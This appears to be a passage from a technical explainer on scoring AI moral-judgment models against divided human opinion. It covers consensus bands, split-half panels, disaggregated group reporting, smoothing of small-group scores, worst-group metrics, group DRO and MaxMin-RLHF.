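*h*(1 − *h*)/(*n* − 1) + *j*(1 − *j*)/(*m* − 1)

They can subtract this from each case's squared gap and average the results. A proportional judge then scores about zero, provided that other raters decided each case's band.

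### Separating the raters who sort from those who score

If a researcher uses the same raters' answers both to sort cases into agreement bands and to score the judge, chance affects both steps. Suppose every case in a test truly divides people 70/30, and ten raters judge each one. Some panels will split 5–5 and others 9–1, so the cases will spread over all the bands even though they are equally contested. The table shows what the researcher would find for two judges.

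| Apparent consensus | Share of cases | Gap, always the majority's verdict | Gap, always 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 0.6 | 34% | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 or 0.8 | 51% | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 or 1.0 | 15% | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| True gap on every case | | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The first judge's true gap is the same on every case, but it seems to get much worse as people disagree more. The second matches people perfectly, but seems to do worst on the cases that look most settled.

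The researcher can fix this by splitting the raters at random. One half decides the band, and the other half supplies the answers for scoring. The researcher then swaps the halves and averages the two results. In this example, the first judge's average gap would be 0.30 in every band. The second judge's would be about 0.17 in every band, all of it noise from scoring against only five raters.

Comparing the two halves also gives a direct estimate of noise. Near an even split, two halves of 16 raters would differ by about 0.14 on average. This is √2 times the noise for 32 raters and 32 runs, so the researcher has to divide it by √2 before comparing it with a gap measured on the full panel.

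Russo and colleagues used the same 32 verdicts for both sorting and scoring. With 32 raters, the distortion is smaller than in the table, but it still contributes to the rise in the gap.

Splitting the panel removes this bias from the scores but leaves many cases in the wrong bands. Three raters are far too few, as the earlier arithmetic showed, and even 32 are few for bands only 0.1 wide. A case with a true consensus of 0.65 would land in the 0.6–0.7 band about 42% of the time with 32 raters, and about 97% of the time with 400. Few studies can afford 400 raters, but wider bands also help. With a single cut-off at 0.75, a panel of 32 would put the same case on the correct side about 84% of the time.

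A strict cut-off gives some protection against mis-sorting. To test whether models go along with a clear consensus, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only scenarios on which at least eight of the ten raters agreed, partly to guard against noise. They also published the number of scenarios at each level of agreement. About 18% of scenarios on which the wider population splits 60/40 would still pass that cut-off, but most raters would favour the minority's choice in only about 7% of those. Mis-sorting is therefore unlikely to explain the main result, that even some of the strongest models went against the consensus in 15–20% of scenarios.

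### One-sided answers and answers on the wrong side

A one-sided judge has a gap of 1 − *c* if it sides with the majority and *c* if it sides with the minority. These gaps are easy to tell apart at a consensus of 0.95, where they are 0.05 and 0.95, but harder at 0.55, where they are 0.45 and 0.55. Each band therefore also needs its own accuracy score against the majority labels, to show how often the judge sides with the majority.

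The kidney-allocation study mentioned earlier, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), found both kinds of error. The researchers took their scenarios and human answers from earlier experiments. Each scenario has two patients and one available kidney.

The first experiment used 14 scenarios. In nine, the patients differed in only one of age, drinking habits or number of dependents, and the other five combined these differences. Each model answered the full set 60 times, giving 840 answers per model. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers. The models' rates ranged from 0.24% (Llama-3.3-70B, two answers out of 840) to 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku).

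These percentages measure how varied the answers were, but not whether the models favoured the same patients as people. A second experiment compared eight types of patient in all 28 possible pairs, with 289 people and 30 runs per model. Every model agreed with people on which two types ranked highest and which two ranked lowest. Among the middle four, people generally gave more weight to age than to drinking, while many models did the reverse.

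The third experiment separated clear cases from controversial ones, using answers from 150 people and 30 runs per model. In the clear cases, one patient was better off on every attribute. More than 90% of people usually chose that patient, and so did the models. In several controversial cases, most models preferred the patient whom most people rejected. For example, models gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain, while people gave more weight to time spent waiting.

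A habit of siding with the majority cannot explain this result, so it is better evidence that the models had trouble with contested cases. However, a narrow majority can arise by chance. With 150 people, a 55/45 split is only about 1.2 standard errors from an even one.

The researchers also let people and models flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. Models rarely did, even after the researchers reworded the option to say that both patients deserved the kidney or that more information was needed. Further training on 3,960 decisions by 132 people made four open models choose the coin more often, but more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. A judge can therefore express indecision more often without doing so in the cases where people are undecided.

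### Probability beyond the most common answer

Gaps and accuracy both work well with two verdicts. With three or more, such as "acceptable", "wrong" and "it depends", a researcher may also want to know how the judge handles the less common answers. Wu and colleagues use two measures for this.

**Top-2 mass** is the probability that the judge gives to the two answers most popular among people. They treat a higher value as better.

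**TailJSD** leaves out people's most popular answer, rescales the remaining shares to add up to 100% for people and for the judge, and takes the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sets of shares. Lower is better.

A simpler measure is the total probability that the judge gives to all answers except the most popular one among people. This should be close to the share of people who chose those other answers. The table applies all three measures to invented judges.

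| | Acceptable / wrong / depends | Top-2 mass | TailJSD | Share beyond the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 / 30 / 20 | 80% | – | 50% |
| Judge A | 80 / 12 / 8 | 92% | 0 | 20% |
| Judge B | 50 / 10 / 40 | 60% | 0.29 | 50% |
| Judge C | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100% | undefined | 0% |

A different judge scores best on each measure. Judge C has the highest Top-2 mass even though it has dropped both minority answers. Judge A has a perfect TailJSD because it keeps the two minority answers in the right proportion to each other, but it gives them far too rarely. Judge B gives minority answers as often as people do, but it says "it depends" four times as often as "wrong", although more people say "wrong" than "it depends".

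Top-2 mass is more useful when researchers compare it with the figure for people, here 80%, instead of treating higher as better. TailJSD needs to be read alongside the share beyond the top answer. With only two verdicts, Top-2 mass is always 100% and TailJSD is zero or undefined, so of the three measures, only the share beyond the top answer can show a change.

### The same verdict for different reasons

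A judge could match people's verdicts in every band but reach them for different reasons. Machidon and colleagues asked their raters and models to choose reasons from a fixed list, as well as give a verdict, for 300 of their 500 cases. The cases came from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts.

The clearest difference was in the part about duties, where someone gives an excuse for not doing something. When explaining their verdicts, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), meaning the excuse had nothing to do with the duty. The three leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). In one case, a driver claims not to have to pay a toll because the car is stolen. All three raters and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the raters called it irrelevant, while every model called it morally wrong.

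A consensus band would place this case among the most settled, because the raters were unanimous about the verdict. They agreed less about the reason, which was common. On the duty cases, Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of moral principles as the number chosen in both, divided by the number chosen in either. The average overlap was 0.265 between two people and 0.235 between a person and a model. The models' low overlap with people is therefore weak evidence by itself that models differ from people. The shift from "irrelevant" to "morally wrong" is stronger evidence because both the leading models and the smaller open ones showed it.

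All the raters were from a similar Central European background. Also, a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. Changing the case would test whether that reason affects the verdict. If the driver had borrowed the car instead of stealing it, the excuse would be just as irrelevant to the toll but would no longer involve theft. A judge that had rejected the original excuse only because stealing is wrong might accept the new one.

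## Reporting by type of case and by group of people

Sorting cases by consensus shows how well a judge does where people disagree, but not what they disagree about or who takes which side. A judge's score on contested cases could stay the same while it got better at disputes about money and worse at disputes about mercy killing.

**Disaggregated reporting** means publishing separate scores for types of case or groups of people, alongside or instead of the average. An average can hide failure on one type of case or one group. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that scores 90% while getting every item wrong for one group, because that group supplied only 10 of the 100 items. The US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trials to report results separately by race, gender and age.

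Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test for gaps that researchers named in advance, from exploratory ones, which search for gaps. The difference matters when a report covers many groups or types of case. Suppose a judge serves 32 groups equally well, and researchers put a 95% confidence interval around each group's score. If the groups' errors are independent, there is an 81% chance that at least one interval will miss the true value. A gap found by searching therefore needs a second test on new data.

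### Types of case

Researchers can sort cases by topic, source or how much harm a wrong verdict would do. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) sorted 400 short rules, such as "It's bad to start relationships in the workplace", by source. They used 100 each from a Reddit confessions forum, the Reddit forum where people ask if they were in the wrong, everyday stories and the "Dear Abby" column. People and 11 language models estimated what share of the public would agree with each rule, choosing from five options between "under 1%" and "over 90%". The score was the number of steps between the model's choice and the people's most common choice, so lower is better.

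Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had similar average distances on the confessions (0.77) and the everyday stories (0.73). But it refused to answer nine confession rules and two story rules, and the researchers counted each refusal as four steps, the largest possible distance. Without the refusals, its averages would be about 0.45 on the confessions and 0.66 on the stories. It answered less often on the confessions than on the stories, but was more accurate when it did. Refusals generally concerned sensitive topics such as sex and mental health, so a report by case type should count them separately.

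### Groups and their reference answers

Face recognition scores are easy to split by group because each photograph shows a particular person. A moral case doesn't belong to a group, so the researcher also has to decide whose answers to score the judge against.

The judge that always calls abortion acceptable is right for both parties when scored against the national majority label. Scored against each party's own majority, it is right for Democrats and wrong for Republicans. Scored against individuals in the Gallup poll, it agrees with 73% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans. Only this last comparison counts the people who disagree with their own party's majority.

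The mix of people rating affects the labels even when the raters are judging a model's output rather than a moral case. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), men rated models' responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27.9% more sensitive than liberals did.

### Evidence on moral judgments by group

Galarnyk and colleagues scored each model against the most common answer in each group of raters. Nine of the 11 models came closest to people aged 18–29, and the other two to people aged 30–39. Eight came closest to people earning $75,000–100,000. The researchers concluded that models align best with younger, wealthier adults, but the other three models came closest to the lowest income group, those earning under $30,000.

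The groups were small. Of the 100 raters, 50 judged each rule. Only 11 raters were aged 50–69, even after the researchers merged two age bands, so the reference answer for that group came from about five or six people per rule. An answer from so few people varies by chance, which adds to every model's distance from it. The comparison between people aged 18–29 (26 raters) and 40–49 (25 raters) is fairer. The $75,000–100,000 group had only 15 people, and all 11 models were compared with the same 15, so finding the same pattern in eight models is much weaker evidence than finding it in eight separate studies. The panel included 83 people who gave their race only as White but only two who gave theirs only as Black, so it can't support any comparison by race.

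The raters were also estimating what other people think. A model could match young people's picture of public opinion without sharing their moral views.

A larger study found the opposite pattern for age. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people about 25 quantities that the law might judge by reasonableness, such as how long a police traffic stop should last or how much notice a landlord should give before entering. About half the people gave a reasonable amount, and the others gave an ideal one. The models' answers tended to be closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. They also varied less than people's answers and were more favorable to companies and the government. The researchers call these results suggestive and say they need confirmation.

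The two studies used different models, questions and raters, so they do not directly contradict each other. But a finding that models favor the young or the old may hold only for the kind of question asked.

### Weighting judgments, raters or groups

A researcher can average scores for different people in at least three ways. In the invented example below, 100 raters made 2,000 judgments, and ten of the raters made half of the judgments. The percentages show how often each judge matched the raters' own answers.

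| Raters | People | Judgments each | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group, very active | 10 | 100 | 90% | 70% |
| Majority group, less active | 70 | 10 | 70% | 80% |
| Minority group | 20 | 15 | 75% | 60% |
| **Average, every judgment equal** | | | **80.8%** | 72.0% |
| **Average, every rater equal** | | | 73.0% | **75.0%** |
| **Average, every group equal** | | | **73.8%** | 69.4% |

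Judge A wins when every judgment counts equally, because it does well with the ten people who supplied half the data. Judge B wins when every rater counts equally, because it does better with the 70 less active people. Judge A wins again when the two groups count equally, because it does better with the minority. (For this average, each group's score is the mean over its raters.)

Weighting judgments equally describes the dataset, and weighting raters equally describes the panel. Weighting groups equally keeps a large group from dominating the average, but gives each member of a small group more influence than each member of a large one. None of these averages describes the population the judge is meant to represent, unless the panel happens to match it. Weighting each group by its share of that population does. In this example, judge B would score higher if the minority made up less than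 about 29% of the population, and judge A would score higher if it made up more.

Rankings also reverse in real data, depending on how scores are averaged. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio, 2025) compared a new method with another for predicting whether individual people would find a tweet offensive. Measured by F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, the new method did better when every rater counted equally (73.8 to 71.1) but worse when every judgment counted equally (76.2 to 80.0). The first comparison is less reliable than the second, because the 819 raters had given only about 14 answers each and the researchers kept about a quarter of the data for testing, which left three or four answers behind each person's score.

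### A case with no visible gap

Giving small groups more weight does not always change the result much. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that predicts which of two chatbot answers a particular user will prefer. They tested it on PRISM, a dataset of conversations that emphasizes values and controversial topics, and sorted the test items into 50 groups with similar preferences, ranging from 18 to 930 items. Accuracy was 0.6532 when every item counted equally and 0.6521 when every group did.

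Two nearly equal averages do not by themselves show that all groups fare alike. The difference between them is

average over items − average over groups = covariance of group size and accuracy / average group size

A measure of how scores vary with group size is close to zero whenever large groups do no better than small ones, even if some small groups do very well and others very badly. Readers also need each group's score, and here the scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75.

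Chance could explain that range. For a group of the median size, 105 items, with a true accuracy of 65%, the measured accuracy would have a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. The standard deviation across the 50 groups was only 4.0 points. The data therefore provide no evidence that the reward model's true accuracy differed between these groups, although they cannot rule out modest differences.

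### People who often disagree with others

Researchers can also group raters by how often they disagree with everyone else, which requires no personal information. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, did this with 46 datasets of rated English text, including judgments of social and moral norms. They tested 15 methods of predicting ratings, most designed to predict how a particular person would rate a text.

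For each rater, they used the training data to measure how often other people gave a different answer to the same text and what share of the texts the rater had skipped. They then measured the prediction error on answers they had held back, as the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings divided by the squared range of the scale.

A one-standard-deviation increase in disagreement was associated with a rise of 0.025 in this error (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a five-point scale, this adds 0.4 to the mean squared error. A one-standard-deviation increase in skipped texts was associated with a rise of only 0.001, which was not statistically significant. The result for disagreement held when the researchers left out any one family of methods.

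Holding an unusual view was a greater disadvantage than supplying little data, and collecting more answers from the same people might not remove that disadvantage. But the study is correlational and cannot distinguish firm dissent from carelessness.

### Demographic groups and viewpoints

Most reports by group use age, gender, race or education because these are easy to record. These groupings are useful when views differ along those lines. One way to check is to compare how often people agree within groups and across them. *GRASP* (2023) provides a framework for testing whether such differences are statistically significant. In the abortion example, if every answer other than "acceptable" is counted as the same, two randomly chosen Democrats would agree 61% of the time, two Republicans 70% of the time, and a Democrat and a Republican 35% of the time. Party is therefore a good guide to opinion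 on abortion, although more than a quarter of Democrats and almost a fifth of Republicans disagree with their party's majority.

Suppose 10% of people in every age group, party and region hold a minority view. Two people picked at random agree 82% of the time, whether or not they belong to the same group. If a judge that gave the minority's answer 10% of the time stops giving it, its agreement with individuals rises from 82% to 90% in every group. A report by demographic group would show an improvement in every group, even though the judge now never gives the answer that 10% of each group believes is right.

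The ecological fallacy is treating a group's typical view as the view of each member. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) applies the idea to raters grouped by gender, age, education and sexuality. The group labels in its data were themselves uncertain, because some raters had given conflicting answers about themselves, such as two different age groups. Few datasets record characteristics closer to a rater's moral outlook. *Who and What?* (2026) lists the rater characteristics in four datasets. All four include gender and age, two include politics, and only one includes moral foundations, a measure of which moral concerns matter most to a person.

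Researchers can instead group people by their answers. They ask everyone about the same cases, use a clustering method to put people with similar answers together, and score the judge separately for each cluster. This can find a minority spread thinly across every demographic group.

Grouping people by their answers can be circular, because the groups will differ in those answers even if there are no real camps. Suppose ten cases each split people 70/30, and a person's view on one case doesn't predict their view on another. A researcher ranks the raters by how often they gave the majority's verdict and divides them in half. A judge that always gives the majority's verdict will match the top half 81% of the time and the bottom half 59% of the time. On ten new cases with the same split, it would match both halves 70% of the time. Researchers can avoid this false gap by forming the groups with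 one set of cases and scoring the judge on another, much as Lowmanstone and colleagues measured disagreement and error on separate answers.

The P-GenRM result has a subtler circularity, because Zhang and colleagues formed their groups from descriptions of users' preferences that the reward model itself had generated. If those descriptions were inaccurate for people with an unusual outlook, these people could have been scattered among the other groups, where the model's poor results for them would be hard to see. The even scores are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the groups had been formed without the model.

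Clusters can also be hard to name, and they may change when the researcher adds raters or asks for a different number of groups. To compare one report with the next, researchers have to keep the definitions fixed.

### Estimating scores for small groups

Groups shrink quickly when researchers combine characteristics. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, describe a test set of 5,000 hospital patients that included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and six Hispanic women over 80. Of 32 groups defined by age, gender and race, almost half had fewer than 25 people. Evaluators often drop such groups or merge them into "other", which hides whatever is particular to them.

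Another option is to borrow strength, which means using the results of larger or related groups to steady the estimate for a small one. The simplest version pulls each group's score towards the overall score:

smoothed score = overall score + *w* × (group's raw score − overall score)

*w* = *V* / (*V* + *N*)

*V* is the variance of the true scores across groups, and *N* is the variance that chance adds to this group's raw score. Suppose the overall accuracy is 80%, the true group scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and one group scores 60%. If that score comes from 25 independent judgments, chance adds a standard deviation of about 8 points, so *w* is 25/(25 + 64) = 0.28 and the smoothed score is 74%. With 400 judgments, *w* is 0.86 and the smoothed score is 63%.

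**Structured regression**, proposed by Herlihy and colleagues, also uses related groups. It predicts each group's score from a common starting point, an effect for each characteristic (such as being over 80), and an adjustment for the group's particular combination of characteristics. A penalty keeps the effects small unless the data support larger ones. On the hospital data, structured regression was much more accurate than separate group averages, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, and it narrowed confidence intervals by up to 20% while keeping them reliable. Simpler formulas like the one above were about as accurate.

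In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) use a similar structure but can also draw on results from other organizations that have tested the same model. They tried the method on an income classifier in 50 US states and territories, with small samples from each. In a typical state, the group estimates had about half the average error of separate group averages, although the error was higher in two of the 50. On speech recognition, the error fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

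Smoothing can also hide a real difference. If the judge's true accuracy for the group of 25 is 60%, a smoothed score of 74% hides 14 points of the group's 20-point shortfall. This is especially likely to affect small groups with unusual moral views, because their scores are both uncertain and far from the average. Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates tend to understate disparity, and say evaluators should also look at confidence intervals. But a wide interval does not show that groups fare equally. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable differences between groups on some measures in the hospital data, but concluded that the samples for one of those measures were too small to settle the question.

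The interval must also be based on the number of people rather than the number of answers, because one person's answers resemble each other. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed a speech recognition test with 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, race and gender together seemed to have an effect beyond their separate effects. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, the evidence for this disappeared. In the study by Galarnyk and colleagues, the 100 raters also supplied 20,000 judgments, but the 50–69 group contained only 11 people.

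### A model results table

The table below shows invented data for one version of a moral judge. All 200 raters chose between two possible verdicts on each of 200 cases. "Weekly worshippers" attend a religious service every week. The raters also judged 50 other cases, which the researchers used only to find the quarter of raters who disagreed most with the others.

| Reported on | Cases / people | Agreement with individuals | Smoothed | People against the majority | Judge against the majority | Refusals |
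|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 200 / 200 | 78% ± 1 | – | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Family and friends | 120 / 200 | 83% ± 1 | – | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| Work and money | 60 / 200 | 74% ± 2 | – | 24% | 8% | 1% |
| Medicine and death | 20 / 200 | 61% ± 2 | – | 38% | 6% | 8% |
| Weekly worshippers | 200 / 30 | 67% ± 4 | 69% | 19% | 24% | 2% |
| Everyone else | 200 / 170 | 80% ± 2 | 80% | 19% | 5% | 2% |
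| Weekly worshippers over 65 | 200 / 6 | 58% ± 10 | 62% | too few | too few | 2% |
| Quarter who disagree most | 200 / 50 | 66% ± 3 | 67% | 32% | 14% | 2% |

**Cases / people** shows how much evidence is behind each row. Both numbers matter, since 200 people cannot make up for having only 20 cases about medicine and death.

**Agreement with individuals** is the share of people's own answers that the judge matches, excluding refusals. The 95% margin reflects only the uncertainty from which people took part, so a new set of cases would add more.

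The **Smoothed** score is a steadier estimate for groups of people. Smoothing has little effect on large groups, but it moves the score for the six older worshippers from 58% towards the score for all weekly worshippers. The raw score appears beside the smoothed one so readers can see the difference.

**People against the majority** is the share of answers that differ from the most common verdict among the people in that row. Subtracting it from 100% gives the highest agreement a judge could reach. On medicine and death the limit is 62%, so the judge's 61% is almost as high as possible. For weekly worshippers the limit is 81%, and the judge falls 14 points short.

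**Judge against the majority** is the share of the judge's answers that differ from the majority verdict. Weekly worshippers are no more divided than everyone else, but the judge contradicts their majority in 24% of its answers, compared with 5% for the rest. On medicine and death, 38% of people's answers go against the majority, but only 6% of the judge's do. The judge has nearly stopped giving the minority's answers there, even though its agreement is close to the limit.

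The **Refusals** column records unanswered cases so that they aren't left out of the report or counted as wrong verdicts. If a judge began refusing the cases it used to get wrong, its agreement score would rise, and this column would show why.

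## Worst-group scores and their limits

A report with a row for every group is hard to compare across several judges, so evaluators often reduce it to one number about the people a judge serves least well. Three such numbers are common:

- The **worst-group score** is the judge's lowest score on any group or stratum.
- The **gap** is its highest group score minus its lowest.
- The **tail average** is its average score among the worst-served fraction of people, such as the worst-served fifth. Researchers call this conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a name from finance, where it means the average loss in the worst share of outcomes.

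The invented table below gives a judge's agreement with six groups, before and after two alternative updates.

| | Share of people | Original | Update 1 | Update 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Group B | 25% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Group C | 15% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Group D | 10% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Group E | 6% | 70% | 61% | 70% |
| Group F | 4% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
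| **Average over people** | | 84.2% | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| **Worst-group score** | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **Gap** | | 30 points | 30 points | 26 points |
| **Worst-served fifth** | | 72.0% | 69.3% | 72.0% |

Groups D, E and F make up the worst-served fifth, so the original tail average is (10 × 78 + 6 × 70 + 4 × 60) / 20 = 72%. Update 1 lowers group E's score by nine points, but neither the worst-group score nor the gap reflects this drop, because group F is still at the bottom. Update 2 narrows the gap by making the judge worse for group A without making it better for any other group.

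The lowest score also isn't always the worst failure, because disagreement within a group limits how high any judge can score. If group F splits 62/38 on every case, no judge can score above 62%, so a score of 60% is close to the limit. A score of 70% for group E would be a serious shortfall if its members split 95/5.

### The lowest of many noisy scores

The lowest group score is likely to be low partly by chance. Suppose a judge is 90% accurate for each of 20 groups, and researchers test it on 50 cases per group. Each group's score then has a standard error of 4.2 points. On average, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 81.5% and the highest about 97%, so a judge that is equally accurate for every group will seem to have a gap of more than 15 points. The lowest-scoring fifth of the groups will average about 84%. Reporting on 100 groups of 50 cases would make the same judge look worse,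 because the lowest score would fall to about 78% on average.

A simple check is to find the lowest-scoring group using half of each group's cases, then score that group on the other half. In this example, the second score would average 90%. If there is a real worst group, however, noise in the first half may cause researchers to pick the wrong one, so this method tends to overstate the worst group's score.

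Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the gap, and found that chance inflates all of them. They recommend the variance of the group scores because its inflation is easy to remove:

true variance ≈ variance of the observed group scores − average sampling variance

A group's sampling variance is its score × (1 − score) / its number of cases. Subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the observed scores estimates how much the groups' true scores vary. For the 20 equal groups, both variances average about 18 squared points, so the difference is roughly zero. If the observed scores instead had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, their variance would be about 43. Subtracting 18 would leave 25, a true standard deviation of 5 points. Lum and colleagues set negative results to zero.

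An interval around this estimate needs a second correction. Researchers often compute intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling their own data with replacement and redoing the calculation on each new sample. These samples contain noise from both the original data and the resampling, so the amount to subtract is nearly twice the sampling variance. In a simulation with 100 groups of 50 cases and no true differences, 95% intervals contained the true value in none of 1,000 trials with the single correction and in 99.7% with the double correction.

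The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict from US census data who earned more than $50,000, and measured how often it recognised the high earners in each age and racial group. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by age and race, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. Lum and colleagues warn that a small measured difference does not prove a system fair, because the people testing it may have chosen the wrong groups. The variance also doesn't identify which group is doing badly.

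### Testing thousands of groups

Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, too many to measure one by one. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) studies how much data a test needs as the number of groups grows. The tests use each group's distance from the average score, in either direction. With randomly sampled data and equal-sized groups, any reliable test of the largest distance needs data in proportion to the number of groups. A test of the average of the largest distances can need data in proportion to only about the square root of that number. Going from 100 groups to 10,000 would then multiply the data needed by about 10 instead of 100.

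The test needs less data because it doesn't estimate each group's score. If a judge is right for a group with probability *s*, two independent results from that group are both right with probability *s*². Averaging *s*² over groups and subtracting the square of the overall score gives the variance between groups, and a large tail average implies a large variance. The test therefore needs pairs of results from the same group. Among *n* results spread over *G* groups there are about *n*²/(2*G*) such pairs, so they become common once *n* is well above the square root of *G*. If evaluators can choose whom to sample, they can pick groups at random and take two results from each. The amount of data needed then doesn't depend on the number of groups, provided no group is too large.

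A large tail average proves that some group is far from the average, but a small one can still hide one badly served group. If a judge scores 50 points lower for one of 1,000 equal groups and treats the rest alike, the average distance in the worst fifth is only about 0.3 points.

The method also needs a lot of data to find small differences. The bound for detecting a 10-point tail average in the worst fifth is 250,000 results in total for chosen groups, compared with 100 per group for the largest distance. Judging by these figures, which leave out constant factors, the method seems worth using only with thousands of groups. For a report on a dozen groups, collecting more answers from each is simpler.

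### Training for the worst-served group

Developers can also train a model to raise its worst-group score. The best-known early method is **group distributionally robust optimisation** (group DRO), which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied to large neural networks. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over all examples. Group DRO minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a simplified version:

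1. Calculate the loss for every group.
2. Find the group with the highest loss.
3. Adjust the model using only that group's examples.
4. Repeat.

The full algorithm gradually shifts weight toward groups with higher losses. It keeps a weight for each group, and each step draws an example from a random group, multiplies that group's weight by e^(step size × loss), rescales the weights to add up to 1, and adjusts the model in proportion to the group's new weight. Suppose three groups start with equal weights and have constant losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.2. With a step size of 0.5, the third group would have 86% of the weight after five updates per group.

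Group DRO failed when Sagawa and colleagues applied it directly to large networks. The networks fitted the training data perfectly, so every group's training loss was close to zero and the method had no worst group to improve. Some groups still did badly on new data. Group DRO worked once Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early or penalised large parameter values more heavily than usual. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy remained high.

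Those tasks have right answers, but members of a group can disagree about a moral case, and no training can remove the loss their disagreement causes. With the log score, the lowest possible loss is 0.69 for a group that splits 50/50 and 0.33 for one that splits 90/10. Group DRO could therefore put most of its weight on the more divided group and little on a group whose score could still improve.

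Relying on a single group has other drawbacks. As *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) explains, the objective is always highest when all the weight is on one group. For choosing between trained models, *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (2023) argues that this wastes the information in the other groups' results, and that the worst group in one dataset may not be the worst in the next. It proposes giving weight to several poorly served groups. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) provides a way to train on the average of the *k* highest group losses, the training counterpart of a tail average.

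### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought worst-group training to models that learn from human preferences. They first show why standard RLHF lets some groups down. A single reward model fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size, so it fits no group exactly when the groups differ. They prove that the resulting shortfall for a group is at least

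constant × distinctness × (1 − group's share of the population)

where distinctness measures how much further the group's preferences lie from a reference group's than any other group's do. They call this an impossibility result. Group size matters less in the formula than the name suggests, since the last factor is 0.5 for half the population and 0.99 for a group of 1%. The result also concerns a single averaged reward and does not prove that no single model could satisfy every group.

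Their alternative has two stages. The first starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts that person's choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The second trains the language model by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest reward and raising that reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

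Chakraborty and colleagues first tested this on GPT-2, a small early language model, with simulated preferences about film reviews. The favored review was the more positive one in 80% of the preference data and the shorter one in 20%. Standard RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, while the max-min version produced reviews that were positive and short. The max-min version could satisfy both groups because their preferences were compatible.

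In a second experiment, the researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences and varied the ratio of one group to the other. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Majority to minority | Reward model's accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Average weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
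| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

The weighted average is almost the same in the first and last rows, although accuracy for the minority fell by 28 points, to below the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers then compared trained seven-billion-parameter models with their starting model. For the minority group, the max-min model won 57% of comparisons on average over three datasets, and a standard model trained at 10:1 won 45%. The max-min model did no worse for the majority group. But it had learned its rewards from equal numbers of each group, so the fairer comparison is with the standard model trained at 1:1, which won 53%. With 50 test prompts per dataset and GPT-4 as the grader, the four-point difference could be chance.

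### Between the average and the minimum

A developer doesn't have to choose between the average and the worst-group score. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of welfare functions that runs from one to the other. In one common form, the developer raises each person's score to a power, averages the results, and takes the corresponding root. A power of 1 gives the ordinary average, and increasingly negative powers approach the minimum. For the original judge in the six-group table:

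| Power | Welfare score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84.2% |
| −5 | 81.2% |
| −20 | 70.2% |
| −100 | 62.0% |
| Minimum | 60.0% |

The power also determines how much more a gain counts when it goes to a badly served person. At a power of −5, one point gained by someone in group F counts as much as 11 points gained by someone in group A, and at −20 it counts as much as about 5,000.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, used such a function to decide whose preferences to ask about. An AI model predicted which of two answers each simulated person would prefer, and the researchers could replace 20% of the predictions with the person's actual preference. They prove that maximising the average can leave a group badly represented even when the budget could meet every group's needs. Giving some groups more weight can solve this. But with a sufficiently negative power, the best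 allocation is the max-min one, whatever weights the developer sets.

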